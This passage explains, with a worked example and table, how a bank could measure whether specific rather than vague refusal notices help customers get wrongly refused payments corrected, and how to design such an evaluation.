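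$$P(\text{corrected})=P(\text{contested})\times P(\text{reversed}\mid\text{contested})$$

All three probabilities refer to mistaken refusals. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 payments with each of two notices.

| | Vague notice | Specific notice |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who contest | 50 | 200 |
| Refusals reversed | 40 | 120 |
| Success rate of challenges | 80% | 60% |
| Mistakes corrected | 4% | 12% |

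A larger share of challenges succeed with the vague notice because only people with the strongest cases contest the decision, but the specific notice leads to three times as many corrected mistakes.

The bank could randomly assign the wording of its refusals. For example, some customers could be told only "unusual activity", others the payee and the time, and others those facts plus a way to correct them. The bank would then have to investigate a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, by contacting the payees. Otherwise it would miss the legitimate payments that customers gave up on.

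Lenders face a harder problem because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. They could at least count factual mistakes by comparing the data they used with applicants' payslips and bank statements.

For each reversal, the bank should record whether the customer corrected a fact, showed that the rule didn't apply, supplied new evidence or persuaded an employee to make an exception. If the specific notice works as intended, most of the extra reversals should come from corrected facts and relevant new evidence. The bank also needs to count how many forged payments it releases after a challenge.

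An evaluation should also measure how long corrections take. A plumber may not mind waiting a day for a 480-euro payment, but a family whose rent payment is delayed for a month could be in serious trouble even if the bank eventually admits its mistake.
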